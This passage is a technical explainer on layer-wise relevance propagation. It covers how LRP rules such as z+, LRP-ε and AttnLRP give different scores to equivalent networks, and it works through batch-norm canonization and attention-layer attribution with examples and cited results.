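LRP-ε keeps the signs, so the two routes from x₂ nearly cancel in the table. A score of 0.04 remains because the stabiliser absorbs a different fraction of the relevance at each hidden unit.

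The more general problem is that ε is fixed, whereas the scale of a ReLU unit is arbitrary. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function. This change doesn't affect LRP-0, LRP-γ or z+, because they use only the proportions between contributions, but it does affect LRP-ε. With ε = 0.25, a unit whose pre-activation is 1 keeps 1/1.25 = 0.80 of its relevance. After the change, its pre-activation is 10 and it keeps 10/10.25, or about 0.98.

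Rescaling a hidden unit can change which feature LRP-ε ranks first. For y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.1, LRP-ε gives about 0.80 to x₁ and 0.90 to x₂ if we ignore the output unit's stabiliser, which shrinks both scores by the same factor. If we rescale only the first hidden unit by 10, x₁ gets about 0.98 and ranks above x₂.

Scores also depend on the network's depth. If we extend the network y = x₁ with an intermediate unit that copies x₁, the score of x₁ falls from 0.8 to 0.64, because the stabiliser now reduces it twice. A smaller ε reduces all these effects.

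### Disconnected regions in an image network

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele built a large version of the cancelling routes. They arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and ran each one separately through the convolutional layers of VGG19. Each photograph had its own classification head, the final layers that turn image features into class scores. Each head had zero weights for the other three photographs, so three quarters of the grid could not affect the score being explained. We therefore know that those pixels should get an attribution of zero, which is rare in tests of attribution methods.

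The photographs in the top left and bottom right corners showed the same class, so a method that highlights everything typical of a class, whether or not the network used it, would highlight both. LRP assigned no relevance to the disconnected photographs.

Rao and colleagues then inserted a linear layer between the image features and the first classification layer. Most of its neurons reproduce the values that the classification layer would have computed. One extra neuron sums all the activations from the disconnected photographs, and another computes the negative of that sum. Both connect to the next layer with the same weight, so their contributions cancel and the network's outputs stay the same.

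The z+ rule leaves out the negative neuron. The positive neuron collects activations from three photographs, so it outweighs the neurons that carry the real signal. As a result, nearly all the relevance moved to the photographs that can't influence the score. The same thing happens in the small example if we write it as y = x₁ + x₂ − x₂. The contributions are then 1, 3 and −3, and z+ again gives 0.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂.

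The researchers show the effect in heatmaps, without scores. The heatmaps prove that z+ can highlight irrelevant pixels, but they are little evidence of how often training produces anything similar, because someone designed the layer to mislead the rule. With LRP-ε above the inserted layer, the two extra neurons would get equal relevance with opposite signs and pass it to the same pixels, where it would cancel. In their main experiments, Rao and colleagues used LRP-ε for fully connected layers and z+ for most convolutional ones.

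They also varied γ on grids where every photograph could affect the score, and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the photograph of the class in question. Values of γ up to 0.01 did poorly, especially when they traced the relevance all the way to the pixels, while higher values did well. In the small example, γ = 0.01 gives the unconnected feature only about 0.03, but γ = 0.25, a common choice, gives it 0.375. So the settings that produce well-placed heatmaps also make the relevance depend noticeably on how the network is built.

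### Batch normalization

Many LRP users have to choose between equivalent networks because of batch normalization, whereas nobody adds cancelling neurons in ordinary work. During training, a batch normalization layer standardises each unit's values using their average and spread over the current batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the average and spread are stored constants, so the layer multiplies each unit's value by one constant and adds another.

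The original LRP rules don't cover batch normalization layers. According to *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020), some earlier work bypassed these layers in the backward pass, so relevance moved through them unchanged. The alternative is to merge each one with a neighbouring layer, which is possible because two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one.

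Suppose a unit computes z = x₁ − 2x₂, and the normalization then multiplies z by −1 and adds 2. At the input (3, 1), z = 1 and the normalized output is −1 + 2 = 1. We set the relevance of this output to 1.

If the relevance passes through the normalization unchanged, the contributions are 3 and −2, so z+ assigns all of it to x₁. If we merge the two layers, the unit computes −x₁ + 2x₂ + 2. The contributions are now −3 and 2, so x₂ gets all the relevance. (If we also count the bias as a positive contribution, x₂ and the bias get half each.) Rao and colleagues also mention keeping the normalization as a separate 1 × 1 convolution, which processes each image position on its own. Its only input then contributes −1, so the bias gets all the relevance and neither feature gets any.

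Merging is clearly better than the bypass here, because the bypass gives x₁ all the credit for the unit's final value even though raising x₁ lowers that value. Even with LRP-0, the bypass gives both features the wrong sign (3 and −2). If we treat the normalization as a linear layer, which it is, LRP-0 gives −3 and 2, whether or not we merge the layers.

This example depends on the negative scale. A positive scale would multiply both contributions by the same number, so z+ would share the relevance in the same proportions with or without merging. If the normalization comes before the weighted sum, merging can change the proportions even with a positive scale, because each input has its own shift. For example, a unit with an activation of 0 and a shift of 2 enters the sum as 2, so it can receive relevance with the bypass even though it is inactive. It receives none after merging, because the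 shift is then part of the bias.

### How canonization works

Canonization generalizes merging. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues define it as replacing a model with one that computes the same function but lacks the components that cause problems for the attribution method. The user canonizes the trained network once and then runs LRP on the new version.

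The normalization computes s(z − m) + t, where m is the stored average, s is the learned scale divided by the stored spread, and t is the learned shift. How to remove the normalization depends on the order of the layers.

1. **Weighted sum, then normalization.** This is the usual order in VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, three families of image networks. Multiply the weights by s and replace the bias b with s(b − m) + t. In the example above, the weights 1 and −2 become −1 and 2, and the bias becomes 2.

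2. **Normalization, then weighted sum.** Multiply each weight w by the scale of its own input, and add w(t − sm) to the bias for every input. Convolutional layers that pad the image with zeros at the edges cause a difficulty. The padding comes after the normalization, so the padded positions have no shift. The correct bias is therefore different near the edge, and a standard convolution can't represent that.

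3. **Normalization, then ReLU, then weighted sum.** The ReLU blocks the merge, so it has to change places with the normalization first. To make this possible, Pahde and colleagues replace the ReLU with a function that switches at θ = m − t/s instead of at zero. If s is positive, the new function is max(x, θ), and if s is negative, it is min(x, θ). The normalization now comes directly before the weighted sum, as in case 2.

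The paper's formula for negative s has −θ where it should have θ. With a scale of −1 and a shift of 2, for example, θ is 2. At x = 1, the original layers output ReLU(−1 + 2) = 1, but the printed formula leads to 0.

DenseNets need the third procedure. Each block receives the outputs of many earlier blocks and applies its own normalization to them. We have to merge this normalization forward, past the ReLU, into the next convolution of the same block. We can't merge it backward into the layer that produced the values, because that layer also feeds other blocks with different normalizations.

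### What canonization changed in tests

Guillemot and colleagues compared merging and the bypass on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They judged the heatmaps by eye, looking for a strong contrast between object and background. Merging gave better heatmaps for convolutional networks. Both treatments failed for fully connected networks with batch normalization. The heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image, although the networks classified at least 97 per cent of the digits correctly.

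A fully connected network without batch normalization gave good heatmaps on the same task. The researchers suggest that the failure might occur because the digits always appear in the same place, but they didn't test this. They advise caution when using LRP in fully connected networks with batch normalization. The result shows that merging can fail to solve the problem even when it preserves the network's function exactly.

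Pahde and colleagues measured the effect on larger networks. They compared heatmaps before and after canonization on up to 640 ImageNet photographs from each of 50 classes. To measure faithfulness, they blurred image regions in order of relevance and recorded how far the class score fell, with a larger fall indicating a more faithful heatmap. They tested Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to z+, the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, and a mixture of LRP-ε and z+ called ε+.

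| Network | z+ (Excitation Backprop) | αβ rule | ε+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

DenseNet gained the most from canonization. Its share of relevance inside the box around the object also rose, from 0.53 to 0.73 for the z+ rule and from 0.68 to 0.81 for the αβ rule. The heatmaps became much more stable under small changes to the image. Before canonization, many of them had concentrated on small groups of pixels that didn't reflect what the network used.

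In ResNet-18, faithfulness was unchanged to two decimal places, but the share of relevance inside the box rose by between 0.01 and 0.06. In EfficientNet, canonization made the αβ rule worse on both measures. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the αβ rule is a poor choice for this network and name it as the exception to the general improvement in localisation. But their table shows a second exception in EfficientNet, where z+ fell from 0.79 to 0.72. For both LRP configurations, the heatmaps of VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet became slightly less stable.

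Another test used a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, with a dataset that marks the objects needed for each answer. With a configuration that uses the z+ rule in every layer except the first, canonization raised the share of relevance on those objects from 0.75 to 0.83 for simple questions and from 0.79 to 0.86 for complex ones. With Excitation Backprop, canonization lowered the share from 0.76 to 0.70 for simple questions and from 0.82 to 0.77 for complex ones. Because the effect depends on the rule, it is hard to predict for a new combination of network and rule.

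Pahde and colleagues cite an earlier paper on simpler networks, published in 2022 by Motzkus, Weber and Lapuschkin, for improvements in VGG and ResNet. They also cite it for the finding that canonization doesn't affect integrated gradients and other methods that use only derivatives, which is what implementation invariance predicts.

The table is evidence that LRP rules can depend on how a trained network is built. The two numbers in each cell come from the same function applied to the same photographs, so they would be identical for a method that didn't depend on the network's construction. For z+ in DenseNet, the faithfulness score doubles.

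### Does canonization restore invariance?

Canonization removes only particular components, which is much less than turning every pair of equivalent networks into the same network. Pahde and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call the new model the canonical form of all models that compute its function, and when they write that canonization can overcome the violation of implementation invariance.

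The two networks for y = x₁ have no batch normalization, so the procedure leaves both as they are, and z+ still gives them different scores. We could extend it to merge any two linear layers in a row. This would turn the second network into the first, and it would also remove the layer that Rao and colleagues inserted. But a nonlinearity is enough to defeat the extension:

y = ReLU(x₁)

y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

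These two networks give the same output for every input, and neither has two linear layers in a row. At (1, 3), the z+ rule gives the inputs scores of 1 and 0 in the first network and 0.25 and 0.75 in the second. We could add a step that finds duplicate units, but someone could then disguise the duplicates by rescaling them. The critics' networks f and g contain no duplicates, and canonization doesn't change them, so LRP without biases still gives them different scores.

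For LRP-0, canonization can even destroy an invariance that was there before. Consider a unit with a normalization that subtracts 2, followed by a ReLU and a final bias of 1. The third procedure rewrites

y = ReLU(x − 2) + 1

as

y = max(x, 2) − 1

At x = 1, both networks output 1. In the original network, the ReLU outputs 0, so LRP-0 gives x a score of 0 and assigns the whole output to the bias. In the canonized network, the unit outputs 2 and the bias is −1. LRP-0 assigns 2 to the unit and −1 to the bias, so x gets a score of 2 although the function is flat there. This happens because the equality with gradient × input requires the unit's straight pieces to meet at the origin, and those of max(x, 2) don't. Canonization is unnecessary for LRP-0 with the biases included, because batch normalization is another linear layer under that rule.

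Canonization is best understood as a convention. If everyone merges batch normalization the same way, two people who explain the same trained network with the same rule get the same heatmap, and both avoid the sign error of the bypass. Despite these practical benefits, the scores still don't depend on the function alone.

Pahde and colleagues conclude that canonization is an extra option for fitting an attribution method to a task. They tried 1,296 combinations of γ values across four groups of layers in VGG-13, each with and without canonization. The best γ for the lowest layers, judged by faithfulness, depended strongly on whether they had canonized the network. They note that canonizing only parts of a network would add further options.

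### How a recent taxonomy states the property

Sarpong and Commey define implementation invariance as the critics did in 2017, but they judge LRP more favourably. In one table they list LRP as satisfying the requirement under "standard rules", and in another they mark it as conditional. In the text, they limit the property to standard rules in certain families of networks and warn that custom rules can break it.

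The calculations above don't support the distinction Sarpong and Commey draw. They list LRP-ε and LRP-γ among the most common rules, and each gives different scores to equivalent networks. A more accurate condition would be LRP-0 in ReLU networks, with the biases in the denominator. Sarpong and Commey also list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as invariant in one table, but the critics' networks f and g are a counterexample.

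They also observe in their survey that some LRP rules can give relevance to a feature even if the function doesn't depend on it. Any such function can also be computed by a network in which that feature isn't connected, and LRP gives the feature a score of 0 in that network. For example, x₂ isn't connected in y = x₁. A rule that gives the feature a nonzero score in an equivalent network therefore isn't implementation invariant.

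## Does LRP on transformers depend on the order of computation?

The answer depends on the version of LRP. With AttnLRP, an input's score can change if the network multiplies the same activations in a different order. With CP-LRP, the order doesn't affect the scores, but they do depend on which activations serve as attention weights, because those get no relevance.

Transformers need special versions of LRP because they multiply activations by each other. The rules in the previous sections divide relevance among the terms of a sum, where each term is an activation times a fixed weight, so they don't cover a product of two activations.

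### Where a transformer multiplies activations

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others. The layer uses learned weights to compute three new lists from every token: a query, a key and a value. With these as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, and d as the length of a query, the layer computes

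Z = QKᵀ / √d

A = softmax(Z)

O = AV

The logit Zⱼᵢ measures how well the query of token j matches the key of token i. The softmax turns each row of logits into positive attention weights that add up to 1. Row j of the output O is the average of the values, weighted by row j of the attention matrix A.

Activations therefore multiply each other in two places: queries multiply keys in the first line, and attention weights multiply values in the last.

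Suppose a token attends to two tokens. Their logits are 1.10 (about ln 3) and 0, and their values are the scalars 4 and 8. The attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3 + 2 = 5. We set the output's relevance to 5.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, looked for the places where gradient × input loses or creates relevance. They used the chain rule to write it as a rule that passes relevance from the outputs yⱼ of a layer to its inputs xᵢ:

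R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ · xᵢ/yⱼ · R(yⱼ)

When conservation is checked one layer at a time, gradient × input fails in two kinds of layer. One is the normalization layer, which rescales activations to a standard spread. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output almost unchanged, so gradient × input assigns those inputs almost no relevance in total. The other is the attention layer, where the total can be too large or too small because the attention weights also depend on the tokens.

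CP-LRP, short for conservative propagation, solves both problems by treating activations as constants. In a normalization layer, the divisor becomes a constant. In an attention layer, the attention weights do, which turns AV into an ordinary weighted sum:

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / Oⱼₚ · R(Oⱼₚ)

In our example, the values get 3 and 2. The queries and keys get nothing, although they determined the attention weights.

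Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted to include them. They keep CP-LRP's treatment of normalization, but give half of the relevance of each product to each factor. Leaving out the stabiliser, the rule for AV is

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

They use the same rule to divide a logit's relevance between queries and keys. To get from the attention weights back to the logits, they need a rule for the softmax:

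R(Zⱼᵢ) = Zⱼᵢ · (R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ · Σₖ R(Aⱼₖ))

In the example, the values now receive relevances of 1.5 and 1, and so do the attention weights. The softmax rule gives the first logit a relevance of 1.10 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 2.5) ≈ −0.41 and the second a relevance of 0. The first logit's relevance is negative because more attention to the first token would move the output from 5 towards 4.

The attention weights have 2.5 units of relevance and the logits receive −0.41, so the difference of 2.91 stays in the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by comparing it to a bias, since a softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even if all its inputs are zero. The loss can be large in practice. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two treatments of attention in image transformers. AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, whereas holding the attention weights constant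 kept 0.82.

### A product of three factors

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* tests AttnLRP's rule for products on the function

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂x₃

at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can compute this as (x₁x₂)x₃. The last multiplication then passes 12 to x₃ and 12 to x₁x₂, which divides its share into 6 and 6. The scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃) instead, x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. The function and its derivatives are the same, but x₁ and x₃ have swapped scores.

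A proof by Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explains the difference in terms of the chain rule. They show that software can carry out AttnLRP's product rule with ordinary backpropagation if it replaces each product ab by

½ab + [½ab]

where the brackets mark a part that the software treats as a constant. The value is still ab, but the derivative is half as large. So AttnLRP composes derivatives along the network as the chain rule does, except that every multiplication halves the backward signal.

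Gradient × input gives each of the three factors 24, since 2 · 12, 3 · 8 and 4 · 6 are all 24. A factor that passes through one multiplication therefore gets 24 · ½ = 12, and one that passes through two gets 24 · ¼ = 6. The imbalance grows with the number of factors. If a network multiplies ten numbers from left to right, the last one gets half the relevance and the first gets 1/512. Multiplying from right to left swaps these two shares.

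AttnLRP halves relevance only at multiplications between activations. Merging the value weights with the attention layer's output weights, for example, leaves AttnLRP's scores unchanged if both linear layers use LRP-0 with the biases in the denominator, because every path still passes through the same number of these multiplications.

Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each of the three factors 8. At position α on the straight line from zero to the input, x₃ is 4α but x₁x₂ is 6α², which grows slowly at first and faster later. Averaging the derivatives along this curve gives 16 to x₁x₂ and 8 to x₃. AttnLRP's equal split would match integrated gradients if both factors of the last multiplication grew at a steady rate. DeepLIFT has a similar error in the critics' network g, where the hidden activations also do not follow a straight line.

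The table compares the methods. Leave-one-out sets one feature to zero at a time, which we called occlusion earlier. For CP-LRP, we take x₃ as the value and treat the other two factors as constants.

| Method | Scores for (x₁x₂)x₃ | Scores for x₁(x₂x₃) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 | 24 |
| CP-LRP | 0, 0, 24 | 0, 0, 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 24 |
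| Gradient × input | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 | 72 |

The order of computation doesn't affect CP-LRP, but CP-LRP isn't implementation invariant either. A network without a softmax could instead use x₁ as the value and compute its attention weight from x₂ and x₃. The output would be the same for every input, but CP-LRP would assign all 24 units of relevance to x₁.

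### Two networks that read digits

A standard attention layer applies a softmax to QKᵀ before multiplying by V, so the products can't be regrouped. Some transformers leave out the softmax, which makes attention a product of three matrices that the network can compute as either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). For long inputs, the second order takes less computation because it avoids a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens. An engineer could switch to it for speed and change the LRP explanations without changing any prediction.

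*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* tests this on handwritten digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. It compares two small networks, each with one linear-attention layer. They have the same weights, classify 85 per cent of the digits correctly and differ only in the order of multiplication. The table gives the average correlations between the pixel scores.

| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out |
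|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 in both |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 in one, −0.07 in the other |

In these networks, AttnLRP sends half of the relevance through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys when the order is (QKᵀ)V. When the order is Q(KᵀV), it sends half through the queries and a quarter each through the keys and values. The two heatmaps are therefore different mixtures of the same three maps, which helps explain why they still resemble each other.

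The 0.79 shows that what the three-factor example proves also holds on real images. The correlations with leave-one-out are harder to interpret because the researchers normalized each map so that its scores add up to 1. If the original scores add up to a negative number, this reverses every sign in the map, and so the sign of the correlation. The negative value for integrated gradients may partly reflect this. The comparison between the two networks doesn't have this problem, because both maps start from the same output.

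### Models that keep their nonlinearities

The digit networks are toys, and the paper says only that its analysis suggests standard attention may also violate implementation invariance. But a violation doesn't require removing the softmax. Language models such as Llama contain gated layers, which multiply an activation u by SiLU(z), where

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

and σ is the sigmoid. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), AttnLRP halves relevance at such gates as well. For a function with a single input, like SiLU, it passes all the relevance straight through. So u and z each get half.

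The same layer can also be written as (u · z) · σ(z). The product u · z then gets half of the relevance, which is split equally between u and z. The other half goes to σ(z) and from there to z, so u ends up with a quarter and z with three quarters. This example is new, and programmers rarely write the layer the second way, but it proves that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance in a type of layer that current language models use.

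The way a calculation is coded matters even more if LRP works on single operations, because the scores can then depend on which operations the program uses. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) attach rules to the individual operations that the software records, such as additions and multiplications, instead of to whole layers. This saves users from writing rules for every new architecture. Their rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models.

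For addition, they suggest sharing relevance in proportion to absolute size, and this makes even sums depend on the order. Take 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, with a relevance of 2:

| Rule | (4 − 3) + 1 | 4 + (−3 + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute size | 0.57, 0.43, 1 | 1.33, 0.5, 0.17 |
| LRP-0 | 4, −3, 1 | 4, −3, 1 |

The intermediate sum cancels with LRP-0, but with absolute sizes it cancels only if all the terms have the same sign. Transformers add activations repeatedly because they use skip connections, also called residual connections.

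### Leave-one-out as a reference

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* also asks which version of LRP comes closer to leave-one-out in a real transformer. The score of feature i is

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Leave-one-out scores depend only on the function and on how we remove a feature. They take a lot of compute, since each feature needs its own forward pass. In a linear network without biases, LRP-0 gives the same scores in one backward pass, so we might hope that LRP approximates leave-one-out in other networks.

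The researchers used 12-layer BERT language models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from two datasets, SST, which contains short sentences, and IMDB, which contains full reviews. They removed a token by masking it so that the other tokens couldn't attend to it. They also ran a removal test, in which they removed tokens once from most to least relevant and once from least to most relevant, and measured the difference between the effects. A higher score is better in both tests.

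| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal test | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP leads clearly in correlation on SST but barely on IMDB. The researchers suspect this is because features in longer texts are more correlated. On the removal test, AttnLRP does slightly better on SST, and CP-LRP does slightly better on IMDB.

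Leave-one-out itself does badly on the IMDB removal test, with less than half the score of either LRP version. A long review usually contains many words that point the same way, so deleting one of them changes little. This is the saturation problem again, and it makes leave-one-out a doubtful standard for long texts. (The IMDB removal test also deleted blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out scores came from single tokens.)

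In the two-token example, the first token's score depends on how we remove it. Masking the first token moves all the attention to the second, so the output rises from 5 to 8 and the first token's leave-one-out score is −3. If we instead set the first token's value to zero and keep the attention weights, the output falls from 5 to 2, and the score is +3. CP-LRP also gives +3, because it measures the effect of the second kind of removal. Its better match with masking on SST is therefore an empirical result about BERT and may not hold for other models.

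### Is the softmax rule to blame?

The researchers conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error. They argue that the rule relies on the slope at the current logits, while removing a token can change the logits a lot. In our example, lowering the first logit to zero raises the output by 1, but the estimate from the slope is about 0.82.

But the higher correlation could come from either of two changes. Switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP removes the softmax rule, and it also raises the values' share of the relevance from half to the whole. The second change affects how much weight different routes through the network get. Under AttnLRP, a route through the values of six layers is halved six times, to 1/64 of its size, while a route along the residual connections keeps its full size.

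The researchers also switched only some layers to CP-LRP. On SST, switching the last six raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve did, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the middle and later layers matter most. The results on IMDB support this only in part, since switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 and switching the first seven raised it to 0.30.

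Arras and colleagues also found that neither version was better overall. They explained language models' choices between a singular and a plural verb, where the relevant word should be the verb's subject. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.74 | 0.71 |
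| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.88 |

It is unclear why the ranking differs between model families, since the models have mostly similar components. For BERT, the ranking is the opposite of the one leave-one-out gave on SST. The subject of the verb is a sensible reference, but a model could also use other words, so neither test settles which version describes BERT better.

### Treating several products as one

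*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* suggests, but doesn't test, that LRP could treat a larger part of the attention layer as a single unit, much as canonization merges batch normalization with a neighbouring layer. For plain products, Achtibat and colleagues had already shown that when a single step multiplies N factors, each gets 1/N of the relevance. In the three-factor example, each factor gets 8, the same as with integrated gradients. In linear attention, the queries, keys and values would each get a third, in either order of computation.

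This works only if the software treats the whole product as one step. Suppose it multiplies x₁, x₂ and x₃ in one step, then multiplies the result by x₄ and x₅ in a single second step. Then x₁ gets 1/9 of the relevance and x₄ gets 1/3, whereas a single step would give each of the five factors 1/5. Equal sharing also doesn't extend to standard attention, where the queries and keys act through the softmax.

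Work from 2026 has mostly focused on rules for single operations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists another method, DAVE, that holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. Nishankar and colleagues reduce attention to four types of operation and prove that if each step conserves relevance, the whole network does too. They present this as a way to cover new architectures without new derivations. But the splits 6, 6, 12 and 12, 6, 6 both conserve relevance, so the proof doesn't rule out a dependence on the order of computation.

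The RelP+QK variant in *Matryoshka attribution* gives up conservation instead. It uses the ordinary derivative for both products in the attention layer, so regrouping them can't change the scores. In the three-factor product, each factor would get a score of 24, as with gradient × input.

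## What does LRP gain by departing from the derivative?

LRP mainly gains steadier scores. In a deep ReLU network, two almost identical inputs can have very different derivatives, and the rules that favour positive contributions, LRP-γ and z+, remove much of this noise. But their scores depend on how the network is built, and z+ scores can depend very little on which output is being explained.

### Shattered gradients

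A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and its derivative jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Samek and colleagues point out that the number of jumps can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, and that the derivative then looks locally like white noise, which is known as the shattered gradient effect. They gave VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the derivative of the network's "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself.

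Gradient × input inherits this noise, and so does LRP-0 with the biases in the denominator, because the two methods give the same scores in a ReLU network. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the derivative over many randomly perturbed copies of the input, but each copy needs its own backward pass. Samek and colleagues argue that LRP-γ does something similar in a single pass, which is why they call its recursion a smooth variant of the chain rule.

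### How γ smooths a jump

The recursion, in which unit j has relevance aⱼcⱼ, was

cⱼ = Σₖ (wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) · max(0, zₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) · cₖ

At γ = 0, the fraction is zₖ/zₖ = 1 if unit k is on and 0 if it is off, so it jumps when the unit switches on. With a positive γ, the numerator still starts from 0 at that point, but the denominator is above 0 because it gives extra weight to positive contributions, so the fraction rises gradually from 0.

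Take the unit ReLU(a₁ − a₂) with a₂ = 1, and let its own factor be 1. The unit switches on at a₁ = 1, and from there on the factor for a₁ is

(1 + γ)(a₁ − 1) / ((1 + γ)a₁ − 1)

| a₁ | Derivative | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 | z+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Just above the threshold, the factor rises with slope (1 + γ)/γ. This slope is 101 for γ = 0.01, which is still nearly a jump, but only 5 for γ = 0.25 and 2 for γ = 1. A larger γ spreads the change over a wider range of inputs.

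The smoothing also makes the factor a worse estimate of the unit's response to small changes. At a₁ = 2, raising a₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, but using the z+ factor of 0.5 as the slope would give only 0.005.

### Continuity without invariance

An attribution is continuous if a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the scores. Gradient × input is not continuous for the function max(x₁, x₂) with positive inputs. At (1.01, 1), it gives 1.01 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. At (1, 1.01), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1.01 to x₂, so all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂ although the output is the same and the inputs have hardly changed. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a line from a baseline to the input, but this doesn't remove the jump when the baseline is zero. It gives exactly the same scores, because whichever of x₁ and x₂ is larger at the end of the line is larger all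 along it.

Now compute the maximum with a ReLU network:

y = ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

At (1.01, 1), the z+ rule passes the 0.005 contributed by the first unit to x₁, and splits the 1.005 from the third unit into 0.505 and 0.5. We could also compute the maximum as

y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and then z+ gives x₁ only the 0.01 that comes through the ReLU.

| Method | Scores at (1.01, 1) | Scores at (1, 1.01) |
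|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, both networks | 1.01 and 0 | 0 and 1.01 |
| z+, first network | 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.51 |
| z+, second network | 0.01 and 1 | 0 and 1.01 |

Every pair of scores adds up to the output. The z+ scores are continuous in both networks, but which input they identify as relevant differs between the networks. Gradient × input gives the same scores in both networks, but those scores are discontinuous.

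An attribution method can have continuity, conservation and implementation invariance together. If we raise the inputs from zero one at a time and average each input's contribution to the output over the two orders, we get 0.51 and 0.50 at (1.01, 1) for any network that computes the maximum. Samek and colleagues describe the general version, Shapley values, which require the output for every subset of the features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so computing exact Shapley values for a photograph is infeasible. LRP's advantage over Shapley values is that it achieves continuity with one backward pass.

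### Bounds on the scores

People often average heatmaps over altered copies of an input, such as versions of a tissue image with different colours, to see which features matter in all of them. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) compares how many copies it takes for the average to settle with LRP and with the derivative.

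We can write LRP as a product of matrices, one for each layer. Each column lists the fractions of one unit's relevance that go to the units in the layer below. Backpropagation multiplies matrices of derivatives in the same way, so we can think of the entries in LRP's matrices as modified gradients. For the αβ and LRP-γ rules, every column adds up to 1 if we leave out the biases.

They start from a relevance of 1 instead of the output. Under z+, all the fractions are positive or zero, so every score stays between 0 and 1. For the αβ rule with α = 1 + β and a positive β, they prove that after t layers

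sum of the positive scores ≤ 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ

sum of the negative scores ≥ −2ᵗ⁻¹β(1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹

The weights don't appear in these bounds. The corresponding bound for the derivative is a product of the norms of all the weight matrices, so it grows with the weights.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, turns a range of possible values into a number of copies. If the copies are drawn independently, the average of one score is within d of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of copies is

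m = range² · ln(2/δ) / (2d²)

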